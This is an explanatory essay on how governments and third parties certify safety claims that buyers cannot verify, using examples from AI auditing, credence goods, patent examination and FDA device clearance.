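# Government and third-party certification of technical safety claims that buyers cannot verify

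## Why can buyers not check, and what does a certificate add?

Certification is a statement by a body other than the seller that a product, process or claim meets a stated standard. People rely on it, mostly without noticing, whenever they buy meat, electrical goods or children's toys, because they lack the time, skill or access to check these things themselves. Both governments and private bodies certify. How much a buyer should trust a certificate depends on what the certifier was able to find out and what it would have done if it had found a problem.

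Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to summarise patient records and answer doctors' questions. The maker claims that the system is accurate and that nobody can use it for dangerous purposes, such as getting instructions for growing a pathogen. The hospital can roughly check the first claim by running the system on old records and comparing the results with what its doctors wrote. It has no comparable test for the second. A pharmacist could type in alarming requests and be refused each time, but that would show only how the system handles those requests. The people who know how to break safeguards do not work at the hospital, and the company holds the most useful facts (how it trained the model, which attacks its testers tried, and which of them worked). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing everything would not fix this, because many of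 the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge even after use

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city arrives at the hotel without knowing whether the driver took the shortest route, and a car owner whose engine runs again does not know whether it needed the new part.

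Most of the theory concerns experts who both diagnose the problem and sell the cure. Some evidence suggests that this conflict of interest affects what they sell. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. The gap is what we would expect if sellers treated buyers who can check differently from those who cannot, though physicians may simply want less surgery.

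In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of credence goods, experts deal honestly when customers are similar, taking a diagnosis to a second expert costs too much, and either the customer can verify which service the expert provided or the law makes the expert liable for providing too little. Every earlier model they reviewed assumes either verifiability or liability. The hospital has little of either, because it cannot see the safeguards, and liability only matters if somebody notices a failure and traces it to the product. The hospital would learn very little about misuse from five years without incident on its wards, because the person who misuses the system may be someone else's customer and the victims may live in another country.

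If the claim is false, most of the harm falls on people who bought nothing, so even a hospital that could pay for a proper check has less reason to do so than the public would like. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe those outside AI companies as bearing risks that they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

### How unverifiable quality drives out good products

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what can happen when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times as much. If everyone could see quality, many cars would be sold, to the benefit of both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth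 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average quality drops to 0.375, and a buyer values that at about 0.56. Whatever the price, a buyer values the average car on offer at less than that price, so no trade takes place.

This is the extreme case. In the milder one, bad cars ("lemons") crowd out good ones, but some trade survives. In both cases, Akerlof argues, the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never happens as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

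Akerlof also listed institutions that arise to counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, and a brand lets disappointed customers punish the seller by no longer buying it. Both depend on somebody noticing that the product was bad, and the hospital, unlike a car owner, may not notice. Buyers of credence goods therefore depend more on licensing and certification. Writing about schools, which certify their pupils' talents, Akerlof observed that the certifier must itself be credible. If employers do not trust a school's certification, its able pupils lose along with the rest.

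Akerlof's argument applies to AI with one difference. His car owner knows the car, but an AI developer may not know its own system well enough to tell whether the safety claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give this as a reason for outside review, in addition to the developer's commercial incentives. The selection effect can still work through costs, because a careful developer pays for safety work, while a careless one spends less and makes much the same claims.

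A badge can help buyers who cannot check quality themselves, but only with the qualities it covers. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a user experiment that simulates a lemons market for AI systems and varies how much is disclosed. Some of the bad systems, or lemons, have low accuracy. Others are as accurate as the good systems but fall short in a second respect. The paper argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if low-accuracy labels reliably flag the lemons. But an accuracy badge cannot identify the accurate lemons, because they carry the same mark as the good systems.

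### Who attests what

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most technical standards, define the standard terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020). The first party is the seller, the second is the buyer or anyone else with a user's interest in the product, and a third party is independent of the seller and has no such interest. A consultant who works for the seller and under its control still counts as first party. Lawyers and economists often use "third party" to mean a person who is harmed without having bought anything, so "bystander" is a clearer word for that person.

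Suppose a laboratory attacks the hospital's system a thousand times and counts the failures. This is testing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, explains that testing supplies evidence for an attestation, which is a statement that the system meets the standard, but does not include one. The laboratory may belong to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer then makes the attestation itself, it has issued a supplier's declaration. If an independent body reviews the evidence and makes the attestation, that body has certified the system.

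Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent to certify. An accreditor judges the certifier rather than the product. Some AI laws call this licensing or designation. Accreditors themselves have little oversight from any higher body. They declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, Carnahan and Phelps note, and in some systems they also assess one another.

In everyday use, licensing means permission to practise a trade, as with doctors and barbers, or to sell a product. Registration means entry on a list. *15 C.F.R. § 287.2 Definitions* treats registration as a separate task from testing and certification. This distinction makes sense because an office can register a company's name and address without examining anything it makes.

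A certificate, whatever it is called, covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, certification does not establish that the pot is safe, even if the certifier applies the standard honestly.

The hospital's claim, "Nobody can turn this to a dangerous use", is about the future, which limits what a certifier can confirm. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about things that have already happened is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. A certifier could verify that the maker ran certain tests and got certain results, but it could at most validate the claim itself. It would probably do this by validating a safety case, the structured argument from evidence that a maker uses to defend such a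 claim.

### How far a pass should move belief

A buyer starts with some belief that a product is safe and then learns that it passed. How far should the belief move? Let p be the probability of safety before the certificate, s the share of safe products that pass, and f the false-pass rate, meaning the share of unsafe products that the certifier nevertheless approves. Bayes' rule gives:

P(safe | pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

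The top of the fraction covers safe products that pass, and the bottom covers all products that pass. Among 1,000 products with p = 0.90 and s = 0.95, 900 are safe, and 855 of those pass. If f = 0.20, then 20 of the 100 unsafe products also pass, and a buyer's belief that a product that passes is safe should rise from 0.90 to 855/875, or about 0.977. If f = 0.80, then 80 unsafe products pass, and the belief should rise only to 855/935, or about 0.914.

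| False-pass rate f | Belief after a pass, starting from 0.90 | Unsafe share of passed products | Belief after a pass, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 1 in 172 | 0.950 |
| 0.20 | 0.977 | 1 in 44 | 0.826 |
| 0.80 | 0.914 | 1 in 12 | 0.543 |
| 0.95 | 0.900 | 1 in 10 | 0.500 |

In the last row f equals s, so the certifier passes safe and unsafe products at the same rate and the certificate carries no information. A certificate multiplies the buyer's odds that a product is safe by the ratio of s to f. Odds of 9 to 1 become almost 43 to 1 when f is 0.20, but under 11 to 1 when f is 0.80. A lenient certifier's refusals also carry less information. When f is 0.80, it refuses 45 safe products and 20 unsafe ones, so most of its refusals are mistakes.

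Buyers rarely know f, the false-pass rate. A certifier can publish how many products it passed, but nobody can calculate f without knowing which of them were unsafe, and for a credence good that stays hidden. One way to estimate f is to submit products that are known to be bad. *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes such a test of the government label for energy-saving goods. GAO invented four companies and submitted 20 fictitious products with fake energy claims. Fifteen were certified, including a petrol-powered alarm clock; the programme rejected two and did not respond on the other three. That makes f about 0.75, but the sample was small, the investigators chose the fakes themselves, and the claims concerned energy use rather than safety. At the time, manufacturers mostly certified their own products, and the programme has since moved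 to independent certifiers. Consumers, businesses and federal agencies had been relying on the label, and states were about to base rebates on it, although nobody had a figure for f.

Buyers rely on the certifier's name in place of f. Mogyoros (2022) argues in *Re-Certifying Trademark Law* that all certification marks signal who is attesting, but need not tell the consumer anything about what the certifier checked. They work through trust in the certifier more than through information. This gives a claim presumptive credibility, meaning that people believe it because an authority has endorsed it, before they have seen evidence. Relying on the name is sensible when the certifier has a long record of certifying products that buyers could eventually judge. It is much less reliable when failures seldom come to light, because a certifier can then keep a good reputation at almost any value of f.

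The false-pass rate can rise because the certifier cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones, or because it has reason not to say which are unsafe. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on certifying AI systems that act on a user's behalf, says that some properties may be impossible or extremely difficult to verify, such as whether a system will ever violate a safety constraint. It also says that certifiers may be incompetent or captured, or may do no useful work at all. Its example is TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. A certifier that depends on the seller's fees also has reason not to report unsafe products. A buyer who sees only the certification mark cannot tell whether the certifier is unable to detect unsafe products or unwilling to report them. The remedies differ, because a better test does not help if the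 certifier is unwilling to run it.

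## What does a patent say about whether an invention works?

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention. In the United States, this right lasts for twenty years from the application date. A patent does not certify quality or safety, but people draw conclusions about the invention from it because the US Patent and Trademark Office examines each application before granting a patent, and the grant carries a government seal. Companies print "patented" on toothpaste, and start-ups show their patents to investors. Whether these conclusions are reasonable depends on what the examiner checked.

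### What a US examiner checks

*Misleading Patent Signals* (Reilly, 2024) goes through the conditions for a patent, all of which are in the Patent Act. The invention must be the kind of thing that patents cover, such as a machine or a chemical compound, and not a law of nature or an abstract idea. It must be useful, and it must be new, meaning that nobody had already patented it, described it in print, sold it or used it in public. Its difference from what existed before must not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The application must name the true inventors. It must also describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, a requirement that lawyers call enablement.

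If an application meets these conditions, the Office must grant the patent. It cannot refuse because the invention is dangerous, pointless or worse than products already on sale.

Utility and enablement are the two conditions that bear on whether the invention works. An invention that cannot work fails both, because it is not useful and nobody can teach others to make a working version of it. The utility condition is very easy to meet, since the invention need only do roughly what the application describes and offer some minimal benefit. According to the Office's manual for examiners, as quoted in BlueIron's *How does the USPTO handle “incredible” or “wholly inoperative” inventions?*, an inoperative invention is one "totally incapable of achieving a useful result", and partial success is enough to pass.

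Patent law does not require an invention to be safe. Courts used to deny patents on inventions that would injure the public, but according to Reilly, that doctrine faded and finally disappeared. A drug with severe side effects can be "useful" as patent law defines the word.

### What the examiner takes on trust

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on a device that attaches to a car's exhaust and is said to save petrol. The examiner has no laboratory or equipment to test it, and has on average about eighteen hours for the whole application, including the search for earlier inventions. The inventor need not have built the device or run any experiments, and the application may contain "prophetic examples", which are guesses at the results of experiments that nobody has run. The inventor also does not have to explain, or even know, why the device would save petrol.

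Examiners also have to treat an applicant's factual statements about usefulness as true unless they can point to evidence that would give a skilled person a legitimate reason for doubt. This rule comes from a passage in the manual that the patent advisers BlueIron (2024) reproduce. In a legal analysis, the USPTO defends it on practical grounds, arguing that the Office has to rely on the inventor's understanding of the invention.

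According to Reilly, the examiner may object only if the claim looks impossible under known scientific principles, and must cite something specific, such as a journal article. The USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* are a little more permissive, because they let an examiner who has no document to cite explain the scientific basis for the objection instead. Under either standard, an examiner who merely thinks that the exhaust device probably does nothing has to let it through.

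Perpetual motion machines are the standard exception. The treatise chapter *Chapter §10.06 Inoperability* gives the example of *Newman v. Quigg*, in which the Office refused to patent a system that the inventor claimed put out more energy than it took in. A government laboratory tested the machine only because Newman went to court. The court had the National Bureau of Standards run the test, and the machine put out less energy than it took in.

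Examiners can also ask for a working model. The law firm Harness IP (2021) notes that an application titled "Alleged Magnetic Perpetual Motion Machine" would probably alert an examiner, but that not all applicants describe their inventions so openly. It suggests that US Patent No. 6,362,718, on a "motionless electromagnetic generator", might have failed under closer scrutiny.

Examiners do object when information is missing. The legal scholar Janet Freilich sampled 100 rejections for inadequate disclosure and found that all of them concerned missing rather than incorrect information. Reilly cites this along with two more of her findings. Freilich estimated that about 90% of the experiments in life-science patents are not replicable. Such experiments are poor evidence of whether an invention works, but the estimate does not mean that 90% of the inventions fail, since a badly reported experiment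 can concern a compound that works. Freilich and Soomi Kim also looked at patent applications that corresponded to scientific papers which journals had later retracted for inaccuracy. The applicants almost never told the Office about the retraction, examiners rarely found out, and in nearly two-thirds of cases the applicants kept seeking the patent.

The Office also has reasons to grant patents. Examiners must write out their grounds only when they refuse an application, and only refusals are appealed. Rejected applicants can keep submitting changes, which makes a final refusal nearly impossible, and the Office's budget depends on fees that owners pay after the grant. Reilly cites an estimate that the Office eventually approves almost all the applications it receives. That figure overstates its leniency, because examiners initially reject most applications, and applicants often narrow their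 claims to get them through. But narrowing mainly deals with overlap with earlier inventions, which has no bearing on whether the exhaust device saves petrol.

There is a decent argument for examining patent applications lightly. Mark Lemley, a patent scholar, estimated over twenty years ago that more than 90% of patents are never litigated, licensed or put to any other use. It is therefore cheaper to examine every application quickly and leave the careful work to the courts, in the few cases where someone has money at stake. This seems a sensible way to allocate monopolies, but it assumes that nobody relies on the other 90% of patents in the meantime.

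### A presumption about the right

Once the Office has granted a patent, section 282 of the Patent Act requires courts to presume that it is valid. Anyone who claims it is invalid has to prove it.

In *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a challenger must prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence, even if the patent examiner never saw that evidence. The software company i4i had sued Microsoft over a feature of its word processor. Microsoft replied that the patent was invalid because i4i had sold a product containing the invention more than a year before applying. The examiner had not seen the evidence for this, and Microsoft argued that, at least for such evidence, it should only have to meet a lower standard by showing that the patent was more likely than not invalid. The Court rejected that argument but said a jury may give more weight to evidence the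 examiner had not seen.

So eighteen hours of examination produce a presumption of validity that is quite hard to overturn. But "valid" means only that the patent meets the conditions in the Act, so its owner can enforce it. The presumption determines who must prove what in a dispute over that right. It does not require a court to presume that the product is safe or works well, and it gives a shopper no reason to presume so.

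Even on the questions that examiners do consider, the presumption of validity is much stronger than the evidence justifies. Shawn Miller used an econometric model to estimate in 2013 that 28% of all patents then in force would prove invalid for obviousness or lack of novelty if challenged. Courts invalidate nearly half the patents that parties litigate to judgment, but those patents are not typical, because parties settle many disputes first.

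Miller's figure is the share of granted patents that are bad, not the false-pass rate, so a buyer should be roughly 72% confident that a patented invention is novel and non-obvious. There seems to be no comparable figure for whether patented inventions work, although Reilly quotes the view that this is "a roll of the dice". Examiners do not consider safety, so a patent should leave a buyer's belief about it roughly unchanged.

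### A seller who took the patent as proof

The sellers of Vacudex, an exhaust device, advertised that it saved petrol, oil and tyres, increased the engine's power and reduced vibration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, ordered them to stop making these claims. The sellers held a patent on the device, and the patent document contained much the same statements as the advertisements. They argued that the Patent Office must have found those statements true when it granted the patent, so the FTC was in effect challenging the patent, and only a federal district court could hear such a challenge.

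Judge Proctor (1949), writing for the majority of a federal appeals court in *Decker v. Federal Trade Commission*, rejected this argument, and the Commission's order stood. A patent covers the device defined by its claims, not the device's effects, let alone its advertising. The inventor was free to sell and advertise the device, but not to misrepresent it, both before and after the grant.

The sellers also argued that the order contradicted the Office's finding that Vacudex was useful. The court accepted that a patent raises a presumption of utility, but said that contrary evidence can rebut it. It added that an invention needs only one useful function to qualify. The patent application listed several benefits that the Commission had never challenged, and the final order also left out the claim that the device kept the muffler and tailpipe from rusting. Any one of these benefits, if real,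 would have been enough for the patent. The Office's finding that Vacudex had some use was therefore compatible with the Commission's finding that the advertisements were false.

Chief Judge Stephens dissented. He wrote that in granting a patent, the Commissioner of Patents in effect finds that its description of what the invention does and how it works is true. He argued that if another agency could forbid the owner to repeat that description, the owner could not in practice sell the invention, and the patent would be worth little. He accepted that someone accused of infringement may challenge a patent, because that person had no hearing when the Patent Office granted it. But he thought the United States could hardly make the same complaint, since the Office had acted on its behalf.

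The practical worry has some force, but a patent is not an official finding that an invention works. Under current practice, an examiner can let a statement stand because there is no evidence against it, without finding it true. Still, if a senior appeals judge could read a patent on a petrol-saving device as an official finding that it saves petrol, it is not surprising that members of the public do too.

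Reilly cites a 1957 ruling by a federal court in Washington that a patent on a medicine does not certify that the medicine is a good one. The court conceded that some members of the public were likely to rely on the patent as if it did. In 1962 another court, which heard appeals from the Patent Office, held that a patent is not an "imprimatur" of safety or effectiveness.

### Credible signals or misleading ones?

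For about two decades, most scholars who wrote about this took a favourable view. In *Patent Signals* (2002), Clarisa Long argued that patents help investors who cannot judge a company's research for themselves. By a signal she meant an easily observed fact that correlates with one that is hard to observe. Investors can easily count a company's patents, and the count may indicate how productive or inventive the company is. Long knew that the correlation was imperfect, but she thought patents more credible than press releases, for example, because an examiner reviews them and a court can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately misled the patent office.

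Jason Rantanen and Sarah Jack made a similar case for individuals in *Patents as Credentials* (2019), arguing that a patent shows an employer that the person named on it is a government-certified inventor. They considered it strong evidence, partly because the criteria for a patent (new, useful, not obvious) are simple enough to explain in a children's book.

Reilly accepts that patents influence people, but says earlier writers paid too little attention to whether what people infer from them is correct. He sorts these inferences by whether the patent system is designed to convey them and whether they actually correlate with having a patent. This gives four kinds of signal, which the table below lists with his examples.

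| | The system is designed to convey it | The system is not designed to convey it |
|---|---|---|
| **It goes along with patents in practice** | True signal: the invention is distinct from earlier technology and works as described, where examination has done its job | Incidental signal: the managers are organised and committed; competitors had better be careful |
| **It does not reliably go along with patents** | Weak signal: the same information, where examination has not done its job | False signal: the product is safe, effective or superior; it will make money; the government endorses it |

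The two cells on the left contain the same information, and which one a patent belongs in depends on how well the patent office examined it. Someone who sees only the word "patented" cannot tell which cell applies. Reilly concludes that patented status alone is a weak signal even of what it is supposed to convey.

A patent is an incidental signal that a company has some money and persistence, because getting one costs about $22,000 on average and involves an unfamiliar process and usually an initial rejection. Competitors may keep away even from an invalid patent, since proving it invalid is expensive.

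An endorsement gives a false signal when people infer something from it that the endorser neither checked nor meant to say. For example, a buyer might conclude that a skin cream is safe because it is patented.

Long's comparison of patents with press releases is probably still right, but press releases set a low standard. A 2011 appeals decision also narrowed the penalty for misleading the Office, so it is weaker than when she wrote. Reilly replies that the criteria only look simple because "novel" and "useful" are also ordinary English words, which suggest some degree of achievement. Patent law requires much less, so a person can know that the government examines patents and still greatly overestimate how demanding the examination is.

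### What people believe and what they do

Advertisers evidently think that patents impress people. Michael Mattioli, a law professor, collected advertisements that mention patents, including 631 from Twitter. The advertisements were most often for things that people swallow or put on their bodies, such as supplements, skincare products and insect sprays, which face little or no government review before sale. Writing about the study in The Conversation, he cites a probiotic supplement with the slogan "The proof is in the patent". Another advertisement described an earwax remover's "patented formula" as safe, effective and clinically proven.

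According to Alexandra Roberts, who reviewed the study for the legal journal Jotwell in 2023, none of the advertisements gave a patent number or specified what the patent covered. A patent on an insect spray, for example, may cover only the nozzle or the pattern on the can. Some companies have registered phrases such as "PATENTED INGREDIENTS", for cosmetics, as trademarks with the same office that grants patents.

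Mattioli infers from a collection of advertisements that consumers take "patented" as a sign of safety. This is plausible, since advertisers presumably know what persuades buyers, but the advertisements show only what sellers hope buyers will think. He planned to survey consumers next.

*Perception Pending* (Billy and Sukhatme, 2025) reports two experiments on how buyers respond to patent status. In a randomised online experiment, participants who saw a product's patent status displayed more conspicuously rated the product as more innovative and better made, but were no more inclined to buy it. In the second experiment, the researchers made patent status more prominent in a small chain of pharmacies. They found no evidence that customers responded, using more than four years of checkout scanner data. A small chain might not reveal a small effect, but the result agrees with the online finding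 about buying.

*The Apathy Economy* (Milczarek-Desai and Bambauer, 2026) found that consumers would not pay more for a patented product, across different products and different kinds of consumer. The paper suggests that companies still advertise their patents because the same material also reaches other audiences, including potential employees, and because it helps the brand. Another reason, which Billy and Sukhatme mention, is that marking a product as patented can help the owner collect damages from a competitor who copies it.

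The evidence from crowdfunding, in which many people each put a small sum towards a product that may not exist yet, is more mixed. Cotropia (2021), in *Patents as Signals of Quality in Crowdfunding*, studied 9,184 Kickstarter campaigns and also ran mock campaigns. In his survey, 35% of respondents said they would be more likely to buy a product if it had a patent, and 64% said they would be more likely to invest in it. For "patent pending", the figures were about 16% and a third. In actual campaigns, however, a patent had no statistically significant effect on success, while "patent pending" raised the chances of success.

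This is odd, because "patent pending" means only that someone has filed an application and paid a fee, which for a provisional application can be $300, or $120 for a small business. An examiner may not have looked at it. In the real campaigns, people who had filed an application may have been better organised than those who had not, but that cannot explain the results of the mock campaigns.

Reilly, who had read the Cotropia study and an early version of Billy and Sukhatme's, concluded that misleading signals clearly affect what ordinary people think of a product, but that the effect on their decisions is uncertain. He therefore recommended no large reform of the patent system. Later work on prices makes a large effect on purchases look even less likely. But a false belief can also influence how people use a product. Someone who would have bought the earwax remover anyway, and who thinks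 the government has vouched for it, may use it less carefully, and neither a price experiment nor checkout-scanner data would show that.

### Investors and Theranos

Some professional investors, who have lawyers and have seen many patents, are harder to fool. In interviews and surveys that Reilly reviews, investors in medical devices discounted provisional applications, and one venture capitalist described closely examining whether a company's patents were valid. But start-ups in some industries can hardly raise early money without at least a pending application, and software start-ups with patents did better at raising venture capital. Investors often gave vague reasons for valuing patents, and some in software called them "magic dust".

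It may be partly rational for investors to look for patents. A patent is decent evidence of organised management, and investors do mention that. They may also look for patents because other investors do, or because thorough checking is expensive and might annoy the founder enough to lose the deal.

The usual example is Theranos, which promised to run blood tests at home on a single drop from a finger prick. It raised hundreds of millions of dollars but never came close to a working product. The company had dozens of patents, which it featured on its website and in its lobby, and admiring press coverage mentioned them. Commentators later argued that the patents gave the technology undeserved credibility because people took them as the government's word that it worked.

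Theranos's patents could all have been granted under the normal rules. An applicant does not have to build the machine, the examiner presumes that it works, and a blood test from one drop breaks no law of physics. A company can therefore hold dozens of patents without having a working product. We do not know how much the patents helped Theranos raise money, because it also had a celebrated founder, large corporate partners and a willingness to commit fraud, and we cannot observe how its fundraising would have gone without the patents. Reilly seems right to treat the case as a warning rather than a measurement of the patents' effect.

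### The French disclaimer

Under France's patent law of 1844, the state granted patents at the applicant's own risk, without examining the invention's merits, and expressly did not guarantee that the invention was real, new or any good. To prevent patent owners from implying a government endorsement, the law required anyone who mentioned a patent in an advertisement or on a product to add the words *sans garantie du gouvernement* ("without government guarantee"), on pain of a fine. Manufacturers shortened this to S.G.D.G., which can still be found on old French tools and kitchenware.

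The requirement ended with a new patent law in 1968, which also introduced an official search for earlier inventions. The search gave the state some reason to drop the disclaimer, but it covered only novelty. The old law had also disclaimed merit, which the state still did not check. It is hard to know how well the disclaimer had worked. A buyer who did not know what the four capital letters stamped next to *breveté* ("patented") stood for might well have taken them for another mark of distinction.

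### Who judges quality?

American patent law has no such disclaimer, and in theory it does not need one, because buyers are supposed to judge quality. *Drugs, Patents, and Well-Being* (2021) describes patent law as "parasitic on the marketplace". The Office grants the right to exclude competitors without checking whether the invention is any good, and the inventor of something useless earns nothing because nobody buys it. Supporters of patents see this as an advantage over government prizes, since no official has to guess what an invention is worth.

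The argument depends on buyers and investors judging inventions for themselves. Reilly points out that some of them treat the patent as a sign of what the invention is worth, while the Office has left that question to them. To the extent that this happens, nobody has judged the invention, and the price partly reflects an assessment that never took place. He suggests that even a rough official judgement of quality might then be more reliable than the one people imagine they already have, but he does not recommend introducing one.

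The shopping experiments suggest that consumers seldom rely on patents in this circular way, perhaps because they can judge a product by its price, its brand and their past use of it. Investors in a new technology often lack such information, and they seem to give patents more weight.

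## What does a regulator's approval vouch for?

Unlike a patent examiner, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether medical devices are safe, but how closely it looks depends on the device. For some devices it reads full reports of clinical trials. For others it compares the device with an older one, and for the simplest it may only record who makes them. In the European Union, the makers of many products attach the CE mark without an outside review. Buyers who see only a few letters on a box can't tell how closely anyone checked the product.

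### Registration and the maker's own word

Companies that make or distribute devices for the US market generally have to register with the FDA every year and list their devices. FDA staff may contact a newly registered factory abroad to confirm its address and what it makes. None of this involves a judgement about whether the devices work or are safe.

A supplier's declaration goes further than registration, because the manufacturer must assess the product against legal requirements. The main example is the CE mark, which EU law requires on toys, machinery, electrical goods, medical devices and many other products. The manufacturer, not a government office, attaches the mark. For lower-risk products, the manufacturer assesses the hazards, runs or commissions tests, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration that the product meets every EU law that requires the mark. Authorities do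 not normally see the file before the product goes on sale, but they can demand it later and order an unsafe product off the market.

EU law requires makers of riskier products to use a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker of an ordinary wheelchair can declare conformity without one. If a simple device is sterile or takes measurements, a notified body must check those aspects. Medium-risk and high-risk devices, up to and including pacemakers, need a notified body's certificate. The French breast-implant scandal showed that how reliable a certificate is depends on the notified body that issued it.

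EU product laws mostly state aims, such as preventing toys from choking children, and leave the details to technical standards. The European Commission asks one of three European standards bodies to write a standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a product that meets it has a legal presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show conformity another way.

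The standard can also determine whether an outsider examines the product. Under the EU's 2009 toy safety directive, a manufacturer that has followed harmonised standards covering all the safety requirements for a toy can declare conformity itself. If no such standard exists, or the manufacturer has followed only part of it, a notified body must examine a specimen. This is sensible for a plush rabbit, whose hazards toymakers have known for decades, but it relies heavily on the people who wrote the standard. If they overlooked a hazard, the manufacturer is still legally responsible for it, but the toy may reach children without anyone outside the company checking for it. The EU AI Act takes much the same approach.

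### Clearance and approval

In 1976, Congress introduced federal review of medical devices before sale, after several devices had failed badly. About 2.2 million American women had used the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, and by mid-1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths. The new law sorted devices into three classes by risk, with elastic bandages in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III.

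In principle, a new Class III device needs premarket approval (PMA). But Congress could not take every existing device off the market while the FDA reviewed it, so it let the old ones stay. To keep their makers from having a monopoly, it also let competitors sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the statute.

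The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that a maker gets a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device the maker picks from those already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the FDA considers whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, and whether the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data can include engineering, sterility and software tests, and sometimes clinical results. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory first.

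An applicant for premarket approval has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the application includes laboratory studies and clinical investigations, with data on every subject, complications, device failures and patient complaints. It must also describe how the device works and how it is made, and include the proposed label. The FDA may send the application to a panel of outside experts. After approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that affects safety or effectiveness, and it must report deaths and serious injuries.

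| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | The device is as safe and effective as an older one | There is reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective |
| Average FDA review time, from a 1987 hearing | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Cost per device, from a 1995 ruling | $50 to $2,000 | $111,000 to $828,000 |
| Devices authorised in 2005 | 3,148 | 32 |

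The costs in the table appear in a later opinion of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The review times are better known, because the US Supreme Court cited both in 1996 and repeated the longer one, 1,200 hours, in 2008. The Justice Department also used the 1,200 hours in its brief for the 2008 case, citing the Court's earlier opinion. That figure dates from 1987, so it was already two decades old. The 20 hours are probably also out of date. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* puts the average 510(k) submission at over 1,000 pages, more than twice its length in 2009, which would be hard to review properly in 20 hours.

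Even in the deeper review, the FDA mostly judges evidence that the maker has produced, so approval does not mean that the government has tested the device. Approval also does not mean that the device is harmless, because the FDA weighs probable benefit against probable injury. Under a related procedure, it authorised a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. That may well have been the right decision, but it did not mean that the pump was safe.

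A more basic weakness of clearance is that if the older device, or predicate, was dangerous, an equally dangerous new one passes. The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with a still older device, and so on back to 1976. Even if each comparison is reasonable, the newest device can end up very different from the original.

Defenders, including Shapiro in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, reply that this is the right approach for most medical devices. Shapiro gives an older figure of 98% for the share of reviewed devices that enter this way. It would be wasteful to make every new syringe manufacturer prove from scratch that syringes work. The FDA adds that most of the device types involved have a long record without safety concerns. It has also barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 1,477 of them since 2012.

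The FDA also points out that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices are recalled each year in either of the two more serious categories. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is not a false-pass rate, because it counts only problems that somebody found. It is also an annual rate. If 2% of devices were recalled each year, independently of earlier recalls, about 18% would be recalled at least once within ten years.

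A buyer should therefore have roughly as much confidence in a cleared device as in its predicate. That may be a lot if doctors have used the predicate for thirty years and would have noticed its failures, but it is much less if the predicate is only two years old.

### Two injured patients

Courts have had to decide whether either kind of review protects a manufacturer from lawsuits. In the United States, people injured by a product usually sue under state law, for example by claiming that the maker designed it negligently. But the 1976 Act forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. Manufacturers argued that a jury verdict against them would be such a requirement, so federal law should override, or "pre-empt", it.

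Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker. It failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, which carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 through its 510(k) process, as substantially equivalent to leads already on sale. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims against Medtronic proceed. It agreed with the lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead on the same terms as its older competitors, without requiring it to take any particular form. In its clearance letter, the FDA had told Medtronic that clearance did not "in any way denote official FDA approval of your device".

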